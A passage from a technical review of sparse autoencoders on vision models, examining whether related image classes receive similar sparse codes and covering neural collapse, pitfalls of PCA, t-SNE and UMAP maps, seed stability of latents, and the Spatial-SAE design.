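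The team also compared pairs of vision models from the DINO and CLIP families, using class tokens for ImageNet validation images. Sparse codes from one model usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This may be partly because the SAEs were trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's code as well as from its own. The codes were also twice as long as the activations, which gives a linear predictor more inputs. The experiment measured agreement between models rather than between codes and WordNet.

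Little direct evidence shows how SAEs change relations among classes. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025), a paper on language models, calls the geometric effects of sparse encoding insufficiently explored. No published study of vision SAEs seems to have run the full test on class mean codes, with WordNet distances, shuffled names and raw activations. We therefore rely on partial tests and studies of the activations themselves.

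### Four SAEs on Imagenette

*Projecting Assumptions* partially tests whether similar classes receive similar codes. It compares ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE SAEs, using whole codes as well as F1 scores. Each SAE had 200 latents, far fewer than the dimensions of an activation, and was trained for 50 epochs on all 261 DINOv2 vectors per image, including patches and the class token.

For each SAE, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the codes of individual data points and sorted the matrix by class. In all four SAEs, different classes had largely uncorrelated codes. The researchers also built a second matrix of how often and how strongly pairs of latents were active together, sorted by the class that activated each latent most strongly. The earlier finding that latents tended to be active together across classes, though less so in SpaDE, comes from this second matrix.

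Weak latents could explain both of these seemingly contradictory results. Suppose a picture of an English springer has the code (10, 0, 1, 1) and a picture of a garbage truck has (0, 10, 1, 1). The cosine of the codes is only 0.02 because the strong latents dominate. But the last two latents are always active together, so their similarity is 1. If one is slightly stronger on springers and the other on trucks, the second matrix shows a link between the classes that barely appears in the first.

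The best latents also differed between classes, as did F1 scores for the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The researchers interpret the variation in F1 scores as a sign that some classes are harder to separate linearly. They also found SpaDE latents for the eyes, ears and snouts of dogs, for church windows, and for foreground and background. A latent for eyes or backgrounds could easily be active on several classes, so some overlap between classes may be meaningful.

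Uncorrelated codes support the class claim but not the similarity claim, as with the invented SAE that had one latent per class. In one toy experiment, Hindupur and colleagues treat correlations between clusters of data as a failure to separate concepts. By that standard, a latent that corgis and terriers share would count against an SAE, even though we would hope to find one. The researchers acknowledge that they studied mutually exclusive concepts and that overlapping ones may call for a different pattern.

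The experiment isn't evidence against semantic grouping either. Imagenette has almost no related classes, so even an SAE whose codes followed WordNet perfectly might give most of them nearly uncorrelated codes. SpaDE's reference points probably also lower the correlations, because two classes share a latent only if both have activations near the same point. The same matrices for 20 dog breeds and 20 kinds of vehicle would be far more informative.

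### Neural collapse

Training a supervised classifier may remove the similarities between classes. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by pushing the classes further apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the last-layer activations during this phase. They trained three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for 300 to 350 epochs.

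The activations of images in the same class moved towards a single point, the class mean. After centring, the class means became more equal in length, and the angles between them became more equal too. This is *neural collapse*. We can work out the cosine c that every pair would have in the end. Take K centred class means, each of length 1. Centring makes them add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

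```
0 = K + K(K − 1)c,   so   c = −1/(K − 1)
```

The first K comes from multiplying each mean by itself, and the rest comes from the K(K − 1) products of different means. The value of c is −0.17 for the seven toy classes and −0.001 for 1,000 classes. All pairs of classes would then be equally far apart, with a corgi as far from a terrier as from a truck, so a comparison with WordNet would be impossible. An SAE trained on such activations could use one latent per class, and a dog latent would offer no advantage. Flovik's heatmaps for fine-tuned classifiers look roughly like this, though Imagenette's unrelated classes could produce the same pattern without any collapse.

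However, complete collapse is an idealisation. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse develops gradually and begins before training accuracy reaches 100%. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) notes that a perfect arrangement also requires the number of classes to be at most one more than the dimension of the activation. ResNet-18's 512 dimensions are too few to place 1,000 ImageNet classes at exactly equal angles, but ResNet-50's 2,048 are enough. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset did not show collapse on test images, which is another reason to compute class means from held-out images.

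The average cosine between class means is a poor measure of collapse. The equation above holds for any centred vectors of equal length if c is their average cosine, so the average is −1/(K − 1) whether or not dogs are closer to each other than to trucks. Collapse removes the spread around this average. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) measures that spread at each layer as the average absolute difference between the cosines and −1/(K − 1). It would make sense to report the same measure alongside a rank correlation, which depends only on order and so can be high even when the differences between pairs are tiny.

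Neural collapse also makes the choice of encoder important. DINOv2 and CLIP don't train on ImageNet's class labels, so their training doesn't push its 1,000 classes toward equal angles. If similar classes don't receive similar codes in these models, neural collapse is a less likely explanation than it would be for a classifier trained on those labels.

### What survives the collapse

Some structure remains even when a network's activations appear to have collapsed. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the usual measures, the activations collapsed into five groups. But within each group, images were still closer to others from their original class, so airplanes were closer to other airplanes than to dogs. They split each group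 in two by clustering, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting clusters. It identified the original classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The separation was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

In another experiment, closer to our question, they split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, so that the network had to treat two sets of cat pictures as different classes. Complete collapse would make these two sets as far apart as cats and trucks. At the end of training, the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less so than earlier. The similarity could only have come from the images, because the labels didn't indicate which halves belonged together. The experiment is an extreme case, however, because two random halves of a class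 differ much less than corgis and terriers do.

The team also trained a network on CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups. It mixed up bicycles with motorcycles but kept them apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed up crabs with lobsters, while other invertebrates were more distinct. When the researchers formed the 20 groups at random, the network separated the classes within each group much better. Similar classes therefore remained close unless training on the labels separated them. However, the fine structure depends on the network and its training settings. In the five-label experiment, Yang and colleagues found it in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design.

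Evidence from ImageNet suggests that ordinary classifiers learn something like the WordNet tree. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined which classes such networks confuse. When they sorted the classes by similarity, more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for man-made ones. Each block contained smaller blocks, and ordering the classes by WordNet gave the same grouping. Under complete collapse, all pairs of classes would be equally easy to confuse. However, errors are only indirect evidence about codes, because they depend on the hardest images rather than on class averages.

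The researchers also drew heatmaps of each neuron's average response to each class, with the classes in WordNet order. They scored a neuron's relevance to a category by dividing the 25th percentile of its responses to images in the category by the 75th percentile of its responses to all other images. In GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, a later layer had neurons that picked out wheeled vehicles, but an early layer had none. Some vehicle neurons also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because of similar poses. No neuron picked out devices well. Some individual neurons thus reflected broad categories without an SAE, so raw activations are an essential baseline.

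In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) later compared class similarities with WordNet directly. They trained six classifiers, including ResNet-18, ConvNeXt and ViT-B, on a smaller version of ImageNet and made the comparison after every epoch. They represented each class by its output-layer weights, which is reasonable because neural collapse also aligns these weights with the class means.

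Agreement with WordNet rose quickly, mostly within the first 25 epochs, then fell slightly and levelled off, with most of it remaining after 400 epochs. After only five epochs, ResNet-18 had separate blocks for animals and man-made objects. The later decline fits the idea that training pushes similar classes apart to avoid confusing them. Final agreement was higher in the vision transformers than in the convolutional networks. Filus and Żarski measured agreement by the cosine between the two matrices, which can be high for any two tables of positive numbers. The changes during training are therefore easier to interpret than the level, which would have to be compared with a baseline that uses shuffled names.

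Even if a classifier's activations retain these similarities, an SAE may discard them. If an activation has a component of size a along a decoder direction of length 1, at right angles to those of the other active latents, the L1-penalised loss is lowest when the latent's value is a − λ/2, or 0 if a is below λ/2. In a nearly collapsed classifier, every corgi might have a component of 10 for its class and 0.5 for being a dog. With λ = 2, the corgi latent would be 9 and the dog latent 0. If terriers have the same dog component, and terriers and trucks each have a component of 10 for their own class, the activations of corgis and terriers have a cosine of about 0.0025, compared with 0 for corgis and trucks. A rank correlation on the activations would detect this small difference, but both cosines would be exactly 0 in the sparse codes.

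## What can PCA, t-SNE and UMAP maps show?

A similarity matrix for all of ImageNet's classes is too large to read. Many researchers therefore draw a map, a scatter plot in which similar things should be close together. The usual methods are principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP. Each reduces thousands of numbers per point to two, so none can preserve all the distances between points.

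### Maps of images and maps of latents

SAE researchers draw two kinds of map that look alike. In a *map of images*, each point is an image, and its position depends on its sparse code. If corgis and terriers have similar codes, their points should be close together, so this map is relevant to the similarity claim. In a *map of latents*, each point is a latent, and its position depends on its decoder direction. Neighbouring latents add similar vectors to the reconstructed activation. This map contains no images, so it shows something about classes only if researchers colour each latent by, for example, the class on which it is most active.

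A map of images and a map of latents can show different relationships among classes. In the last section's example of feature absorption, the codes of corgis and terriers had nothing in common, although the decoder directions of their latents were similar. If trucks also had their own latent, a map of images would be no more likely to place corgis near terriers than near trucks. A map of latents would probably place the corgi latent next to the terrier latent.

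A map of images also can't show which latents cause images to cluster. A cluster of dog images might come from a single dog latent or from dozens of overlapping ones, so it isn't evidence for the category claim.

### PCA

PCA subtracts the average code and finds the direction along which the codes vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Each code's positions along the first two directions are its coordinates on the map.

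For the four class mean codes in the heatmap example (corgi, terrier, tabby and truck), the first PCA direction consists mostly of the outdoors latent and the second mostly of the dog latent. Together they keep 99% of the variance, but the corgi and the terrier end up at almost the same point because the latent that separates them is weak.

A PCA map of real data can leave out most of the variance. The three-component PCA in *Projecting Assumptions* kept only 24% of it. The direction of greatest variance may also have little to do with meaning. In the earliest layer of the language model Gemma 2-2B, it mainly reflects word length, according to *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025).

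PCA has the advantage of applying the same linear rule to every point. *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) recommends it over UMAP when the axes need to be meaningful. Without rescaling, two points can't be further apart on the map than in the full space, so a wide gap is real. Points close together on the map may still be far apart along directions the map leaves out.

### t-SNE

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that tries to keep neighbours together. It gives each image i a probability of picking each other image j as its neighbour, then looks for map positions y that give similar probabilities:

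```
full space:  p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / (sum of the same over all other images)
             p_ij   = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2N
map:         q_ij   = 1 / (1 + ||y_i − y_j||²), divided by the sum over all pairs
loss:        sum over pairs of p_ij × log(p_ij / q_ij)
```

Here d_ij is the distance between the codes of images i and j, and N is the number of images. The algorithm sets the width σ_i separately for each image so that the *perplexity* equals a number the user chooses, typically between 5 and 50. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy, in bits, of image i's probabilities. If those probabilities are spread evenly over 30 other images, the perplexity is 30.

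The t-SNE loss penalises separating true neighbours more than placing unrelated images together. Separating a pair of neighbours with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to the loss, while placing an unrelated pair together with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 subtracts 0.02. The second error raises the loss only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for one pair leaves less for the others. As a result, t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than larger distances.

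This is a problem for ImageNet, whose validation set has only 50 images per class. If the classes are well separated and the perplexity is 30, nearly all of an image's neighbours come from its own class. The probabilities then contain almost no information about whether corgis are closer to terriers or to trucks, so t-SNE can place the class clusters almost anywhere.

### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph that connects each point to its k nearest neighbours. The connection from i to j has the weight:

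```
w(i, j) = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)
```

ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and the algorithm chooses σ_i so that the k weights add up to log2 k. With k = 4 and neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 give exactly the same weights, and so do 101, 102, 103 and 104. The graph therefore doesn't record how tightly packed a class is, or how far an odd image is from everything else.

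For two points with weight a in one direction and b in the other, UMAP combines the weights into a + b − ab. It then arranges the points in two dimensions, usually starting from a layout computed from the graph. It repeatedly pulls connected points together and pushes points away from a random sample of others.

UMAP has two main settings. The number of neighbours, k, controls how many nearby points the graph links each point to, so small values emphasise fine detail. The minimum distance controls how tightly points can pack on the map. It doesn't affect the graph, but a small value produces compact clusters with wide gaps between them.

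### How sparse codes affect the map

t-SNE and UMAP use Euclidean distance by default, which can group images by how strongly their latents are active. Take two latents, one for corgis and one for tabbies, and three images: a clear corgi (10, 0), a faint corgi (2, 0) and a faint tabby (0, 2). The Euclidean distance between the two corgis is 8, while the faint corgi is only 2.8 from the tabby. Cosine similarity gives the expected answer, 1 for the two corgis and 0 for the faint corgi and the tabby. UMAP accepts other distance measures, as *MASS-UMAP* (2019) notes, so this is easy to change.

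A latent with the same value on every image has no effect on Euclidean distance or PCA, but it raises every cosine similarity. A frequent latent whose strength varies can dominate all three. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation reduces this dominance but amplifies rare latents. For example, suppose two latents have a value of 1 when active and 0 otherwise. After rescaling, the active value would be about 32 for a latent active on one image in 1,000, but 2 for a latent active on half of the images. If the rare latent is noise, the image it is active on may become an outlier.

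Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE or UMAP, and *A Survey* (2025) recommends this for data with more than 100 dimensions. For sparse codes, this step can remove the class-specific latents we are looking for, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance. A latent with a value of 3 on one class in 1,000 and 0 elsewhere has a variance of about 0.009. If it has a value of 3 on half of all images, its variance is 2.25, or 250 times as much. If we keep only 50 components, we may lose most class-specific latents.

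Dead latents don't affect a map of images, because they are zero in every image's code. In a map of latents, it is best to remove them, because they still have decoder directions, which may be close to their initial values. Near-duplicate latents can also make a map of latents misleading. For example, on a map based on encoder weights, the near-silent cluster in the 2024 CLIP SAE could form a large island that readers might mistake for a real finding.

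### Common misreadings

**Distance between islands.** In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the map showed the difference well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the difference. UMAP can fail in a similar way. In an example from *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024), it lost the order of the clusters because the neighbour graph had split into disconnected parts. Starting t-SNE from a PCA layout helps, and *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) includes this step in its protocol for more faithful maps.

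Two-dimensional maps are especially misleading after neural collapse, when all class means are equally far apart. At most three points on a flat surface can be equally far from each other, so a map of ten collapsed classes must place some closer together than others. If the corgi cluster happens to be next to the terrier cluster, this looks like semantic structure, even though the two classes are no closer in the activations than any other pair.

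**Size of islands.** When Wattenberg's team ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, the map showed them at about the same size. t-SNE adapts its distances to local density, so it expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. UMAP's weights have a similar effect. *MAPLE* (2026) traces this to UMAP's assumption that points are evenly spread over the underlying surface, which is rarely true of real data. A large island of dogs is therefore not evidence that the codes of dogs are unusually varied.

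**Gaps.** Wattenberg and colleagues also mapped 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud. At a perplexity of 2, the t-SNE map seemed to show distinct clusters. According to *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists*, UMAP can also find structure in noise, and its developers advise against using it on fewer than 500 points. By that standard, CIFAR-100's 100 class means are too few for UMAP, as are the 200 latents in each SAE in *Projecting Assumptions*.

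**Colours.** A reader tends to overlook a few red points in a mostly blue cluster, and the plotting software may have drawn blue points over others. In a standard machine-learning dataset, Chari and Pachter (2023, *The specious art of single-cell genomics*) found different digits mixed together in clusters that seemed to contain only one digit. They suggest that the plotting order may hide such mixing. Nobody can distinguish 1,000 colours, so researchers mapping ImageNet must also choose which classes share a colour. If they give all dogs one colour, the dogs look like a group even if the clusters for different breeds are no closer to each other than to other classes.

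Supervised UMAP uses the class labels to arrange the points, so separate groups on its map are not evidence that the SAE separates the classes. Linear discriminant analysis has the same problem because it chooses directions that separate labelled groups. Chari and Pachter also point out that common software passes the same neighbour graph to both the clustering and mapping algorithms, so a map made this way isn't an independent check on the clusters.

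### The dispute over maps of cells

A strong criticism of these maps comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and draw maps of cells coloured by type. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the cells in the two sets that appear in only one of them. The average was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. They also ranked cell types by how close they were to each other, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the full data.

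"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" introduces Picasso, an autoencoder that arranges cells in a chosen shape, such as an elephant, to show how arbitrary the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP maps can be. By the paper's measures, the elephant preserved the distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. The paper concludes that such maps are counter-productive for exploring data.

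Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion, because both measures are based on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not meant to preserve. They instead predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. Accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, but below 62% for PCA and the elephant. The t-SNE and UMAP maps kept only 15% to 40% of each cell's original neighbours, so most of the new neighbours must have been cells of the same type. The type labels came from clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but a simulated dataset with known types gave the same result.

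If SAE maps behave similarly, a distinct cluster for a single class is fairly credible, but the arrangement of the clusters is much less so. Lause and colleagues replied only to the elephant argument, not to the weak correlation between the rankings of cell types. Yet we would need that kind of ranking to see whether corgis are closer to terriers than to trucks.

They also found that cell types looked much better separated on t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full data. They take this as a sign that distances in so many dimensions are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. That may be right for biologists looking for cell types, but if the question is how well an SAE's codes separate classes, the map can make a weak separation look strong. Both teams agree that nobody should base further measurements on positions in a two-dimensional map. Lause and colleagues still recommend the maps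 for forming hypotheses to test in the full data, which seems reasonable with SAEs too.

### Maps of SAE latents

Li and colleagues show how to follow up such a hypothesis. They studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2-2B. Without using the decoder directions, they grouped latents that tended to be active in the same 256-token stretches of text (a token is a word or part of one). They then drew a t-SNE map of the decoder directions and coloured it by group. Latents for code and mathematics occupied their own region.

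They then tested the pattern without the map. They clustered the full decoder directions by cosine similarity and measured how well the clusters agreed with the groups. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a latent's group from its direction. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions. These results rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relation is. Some relation is also expected because a latent's encoder weights often resemble its decoder direction, so latents with similar directions tend to respond to similar inputs.

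A similar test would work for image models. We could label each latent with the WordNet category of the class that activates it most, then try to predict that category from the latent's decoder direction, using shuffled categories as a control.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that maps only the latents of a language model whose written descriptions match a list of concepts, such as animals or foods. The tool shows a UMAP next to a *ball mapper* graph, which covers the latents with overlapping balls in the full-dimensional space. Each ball becomes a node, and a line connects two nodes if their balls share a latent.

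The graph revealed errors in the UMAP. Two latents for music albums were nearest neighbours in the full space, but the UMAP distorted the distance between them. One node contained latents for sugar, honey and bees, which suggests a link between food and animals. These are individual examples, selected using automatically written descriptions, which can be wrong. A search for "fox", for example, kept returning latents for Fox News.

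*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) includes a joint UMAP of decoder directions from two SAEs trained on patch vectors from the image model DINOv2. One is a standard TopK SAE, and the other is the paper's own design, which takes neighbouring patches into account. The colours show how abruptly each latent's activity changes from one patch to the next. The new design had separate groups of smoothly and abruptly changing latents, while the standard SAE had mostly abruptly changing ones. Fewer than 0.4% of the latents were inactive, so dead latents can hardly explain the pattern. The colours don't represent classes, so the map doesn't show whether latents for related classes have similar directions. A histogram of the values behind the colours would also show the difference between the two SAEs, without the distortions of a UMAP.

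### Checking a map

For a map of images, the following checks separate structure in the codes from structure that the method has added:

1. **Measure the full codes first.** Count how many of each image's nearest neighbours share its class, and how many share its WordNet category. Then calculate the *silhouette*, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the image's average distance to its own class and b its average distance to the nearest other class. If a corgi is 4 from other corgis and 5 from terriers, its silhouette is 0.2. If those distances are 1 and 4 on the map, it rises to 0.75, and the map has exaggerated the separation.

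2. **Draw several seeds and settings.** Choose the range of perplexities or neighbour counts in advance and show all the maps, not just the clearest. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points that formed a knot. At a perplexity of 2 the runs gave different shapes, but at 50 they were visually identical. Fixing the seed makes a map reproducible, but it doesn't make the map more accurate.

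3. **Map the raw activations too.** Use the same images, distance measure and settings. As with similarity matrices, only differences from this baseline can be credited to the SAE.

4. **Shuffle the labels, then the codes.** Shuffling the labels shows how much grouping the eye finds in random colours. To test the gaps, shuffle each latent's values across the images, separately for each latent, and draw a new map. This keeps how often each latent is active but breaks the links between latents. Any islands that remain must come from single latents or from the mapping method.

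5. **Report how many neighbours survive.** Compare each image's ten nearest neighbours on the map with its ten nearest in the full codes. With 50,000 images, chance would preserve only 0.02% of them, so a figure of 15% is far above chance but still means that 85% of the neighbours have changed. Newer tools can help find the worst areas. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) also helps choose the settings, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) displays the distortion on the map itself.

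For a map of latents, the same checks apply to decoder directions, with each latent's strongest class or category as its label.

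## Would the structure survive a change of seed, method or network?

Class structure in an SAE's latents might come from the image model, from the way the SAE was trained, or from the images themselves, since corgis and terriers look alike before any network processes them. We can separate these sources by changing one at a time and checking whether the structure remains.

| What we change | If the structure remains, it doesn't depend on | What the test leaves open |
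|---|---|---|
| The SAE's random seed | One starting point | Whether all SAEs of that type share a bias |
| The SAE's type or width | One sparsity rule or number of latents | Whether the different types share an assumption |
| PCA or the model's raw units in place of the SAE | The SAE | Whether the SAE makes the structure easier to find |
| An untrained image model in place of the trained one | What the model learned | Whether the images or the model's architecture produce it |
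| Annotations that the analyst didn't choose | The analyst's choice of labels | Whether a latent responds to the labelled thing or to something that accompanies it |

If the SAE contributes to the structure, the structure should be weaker with PCA or raw units. If the model's training contributes, it should be weaker in an untrained model. Olson and colleagues' random vectors, which rarely matched a category, and shuffled labels are similar controls.

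### Matching latents from two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 17 in one SAE may correspond to latent 4,032 in another. To compare two runs, we calculate the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other, then look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Here is an invented example:

| First run | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
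|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Corgi | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Wheel | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The dog and corgi latents are both closest to A, but only one can be matched to it. Pairing dog with B, corgi with A and wheel with C gives a total cosine similarity of 2.10, compared with 1.65 for pairing dog with A and corgi with B. The wheel latent is matched to C only because C was left over, and their cosine of 0.40 suggests that the second run has no real counterpart to the wheel latent.

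Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this method to language models. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the latents twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this criterion, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

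At least one of the unshared latents was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE was unrelated. A single SAE can therefore lack an interpretable latent that another run would find. If an SAE for an image model has no latent for musical instruments, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent them as a group.

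The share of matching latents fell as the number of latents or the number of active latents grew, and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs in which more than 90% of latents were shared. Seed dependence is therefore a particular concern for wide TopK SAEs. Grandien and colleagues averaged the size of their latent hierarchies over three runs, which shows how many latents to expect but not whether the same ones recur.

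The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to that of the full run, but only 2% of the latents closely matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Using one vector per ImageNet image provides only 1.28 million different vectors. Images may need fewer than text, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latents.

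More data might not solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents of two runs converge as data grows, but only under strong conditions, including that the loss has a single best set of latents, ignoring their order, and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change would improve.

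### What may be stable when single latents are not

Two SAEs can use different latents to describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run learns three latents with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns these:

```
(2, −1, 2)/3     (2, 2, −1)/3     (−1, 2, 2)/3
```

No latent in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none would count as shared. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. If latents can be negative, either set can reconstruct any activation in that space exactly, and only the sparsity penalty favors one set over the other.

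Something similar may happen in real SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work on language models which found that different SAEs' latents span similar spaces even when the latents themselves differ. They also cite a study in which the latents that varied with the seed contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in small subspaces that recurred across seeds.

If this holds for image models, changing the seed should have little effect on the similarity between classes' reconstructed activations, but could greatly change the similarity between their sparse codes. A heatmap could change too: for example, one run might divide a group of dog images by breed and another by pose, with equally good reconstruction.

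Flovik provides some evidence from an image classifier. He trained ten SAEs on the same fine-tuned ResNet-18, each with different starting weights and a different order of training images. For each SAE, he found the latent that responded most strongly to a class and weakened the classifier's output weights in proportion to that latent's decoder direction. The ten SAEs had different latent bases, but the curves of accuracy against edit strength were nearly identical, and the same classes were hardest to suppress.

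The difference between the bases may be partly superficial, because latents in this SAE can swap places or change sign without affecting the reconstruction. Flovik shows the bases side by side but doesn't report matching their latents by cosine similarity. Either way, every run produced a latent that could be used to suppress the chosen class, which supports the class claim for this network. The result doesn't show whether latents for broader categories would recur, because Imagenette has so few related classes.

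Changing the classifier had a larger effect than changing the SAE's seed. When Flovik fine-tuned several versions of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, the classes that were hard to suppress differed between versions. He could reduce accuracy to near zero for every class when he fine-tuned with batches of 8 to 16 images, but for only some classes with batches of 64 to 128. He suggests that large batches produce more entangled representations, but did not test this explanation directly. A finding about one ResNet-18 may therefore not apply to another with the same architecture and training images.

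Olson and colleagues found 90 latents at layer 36 of DINOv2 that each covered a whole WordNet category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. We could test this finding by training SAEs with other seeds and repeating the count, without matching the latents' directions. If the new SAEs had latents for mostly the same categories, the finding would hold even if the directions differed. If each run instead found a different set of categories, the list from any one run would depend more on the seed than on DINOv2.

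### An assumption that SAEs share

Changing the seed can't reveal a bias that every run shares. Mencattini and colleagues argue that SAEs trained on patch vectors have such a bias, which they call the *independence prior*. The standard loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each patch, so shuffling an image's patches along with their codes doesn't change it. The loss therefore doesn't reward the SAE for using the same latent on neighbouring patches of the same object.

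Real activations are not independent in this way. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. This suggests that the SAE does not use some useful information, and that some of the fragmentation in its latents comes from the loss.

For example, suppose a dog covers four patches in a row. One SAE uses a single dog latent with the value 1 on all four. Another uses latent A on patches 1 and 3 and latent B on patches 2 and 4, also with the value 1. If both rebuild the activations equally well, the standard loss is the same for both, although A and B each have holes where the dog should be. We can break the tie with a penalty on differences between neighbouring codes:

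```
penalty = (μ/2) × sum over neighbouring patches i, j of ||s_i − s_j||²
```

Here s_i is the code of patch i, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0 with the single dog latent. With two alternating latents, each of the three neighbouring pairs has a squared difference of 2, so the penalty is 3μ.

A smoothness penalty on the whole code would blur edges and small objects. Mencattini and colleagues therefore propose Spatial-SAE, which divides each code into a smooth part with this penalty and a local part with a penalty that favours contrast between neighbours. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the surrounding patches alone, then uses the local part to represent what remains.

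The first test of Spatial-SAE used artificial data with known concepts and 300 matched pairs of runs for each of four SAE types. F1 measured how well each SAE recovered where the concepts were active. Spatial-SAE had the higher F1 in every pair for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85% of pairs for ReLU. It reconstructed the data worse in every pair for TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU, but better in every pair for JumpReLU. Adding the spatial penalty to an otherwise identical two-part SAE raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the more elaborate encoder doesn't explain the whole gain.

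They then used DINOv2 activations for ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labels for each region of the image. For each labelled class, they found the latent that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. They also measured region coherence, which compares the similarity of codes within a region with the similarity across regions at the same distance. These are the results for TopK:

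| Measure | Standard SAE | Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| F1 relative to a linear classifier | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| Region coherence | 15.5 | 25.9 |

Both measures improved for all four SAE types. In blind ratings by a language model, Spatial-SAE's latents also scored higher for the quality of their activation maps and for consistency across images. But reconstruction got worse, mainly for fine detail. The standard SAE explained more of the variance, by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across an image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly.

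The gain in region coherence is not very surprising, because the new loss rewards similar codes on neighbouring patches. The F1 gain is more informative, though smoothing may also contribute to it, since the labels cover continuous regions. The image model was the same throughout, so the holes in the standard SAE's latents can't simply be holes in what DINOv2 represents.

This fragmentation matters when researchers combine patch codes to study classes. Taking each latent's maximum over an image hides holes in its activation map, and taking the mean makes a fragmented dog latent look weak. The criticism doesn't apply in the same way to SAEs trained on class tokens or pooled activations, which have no neighbouring patches. Olson and colleagues' category latents came from class tokens, so fragmentation between patches can't explain why they found so few.

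### Untrained networks

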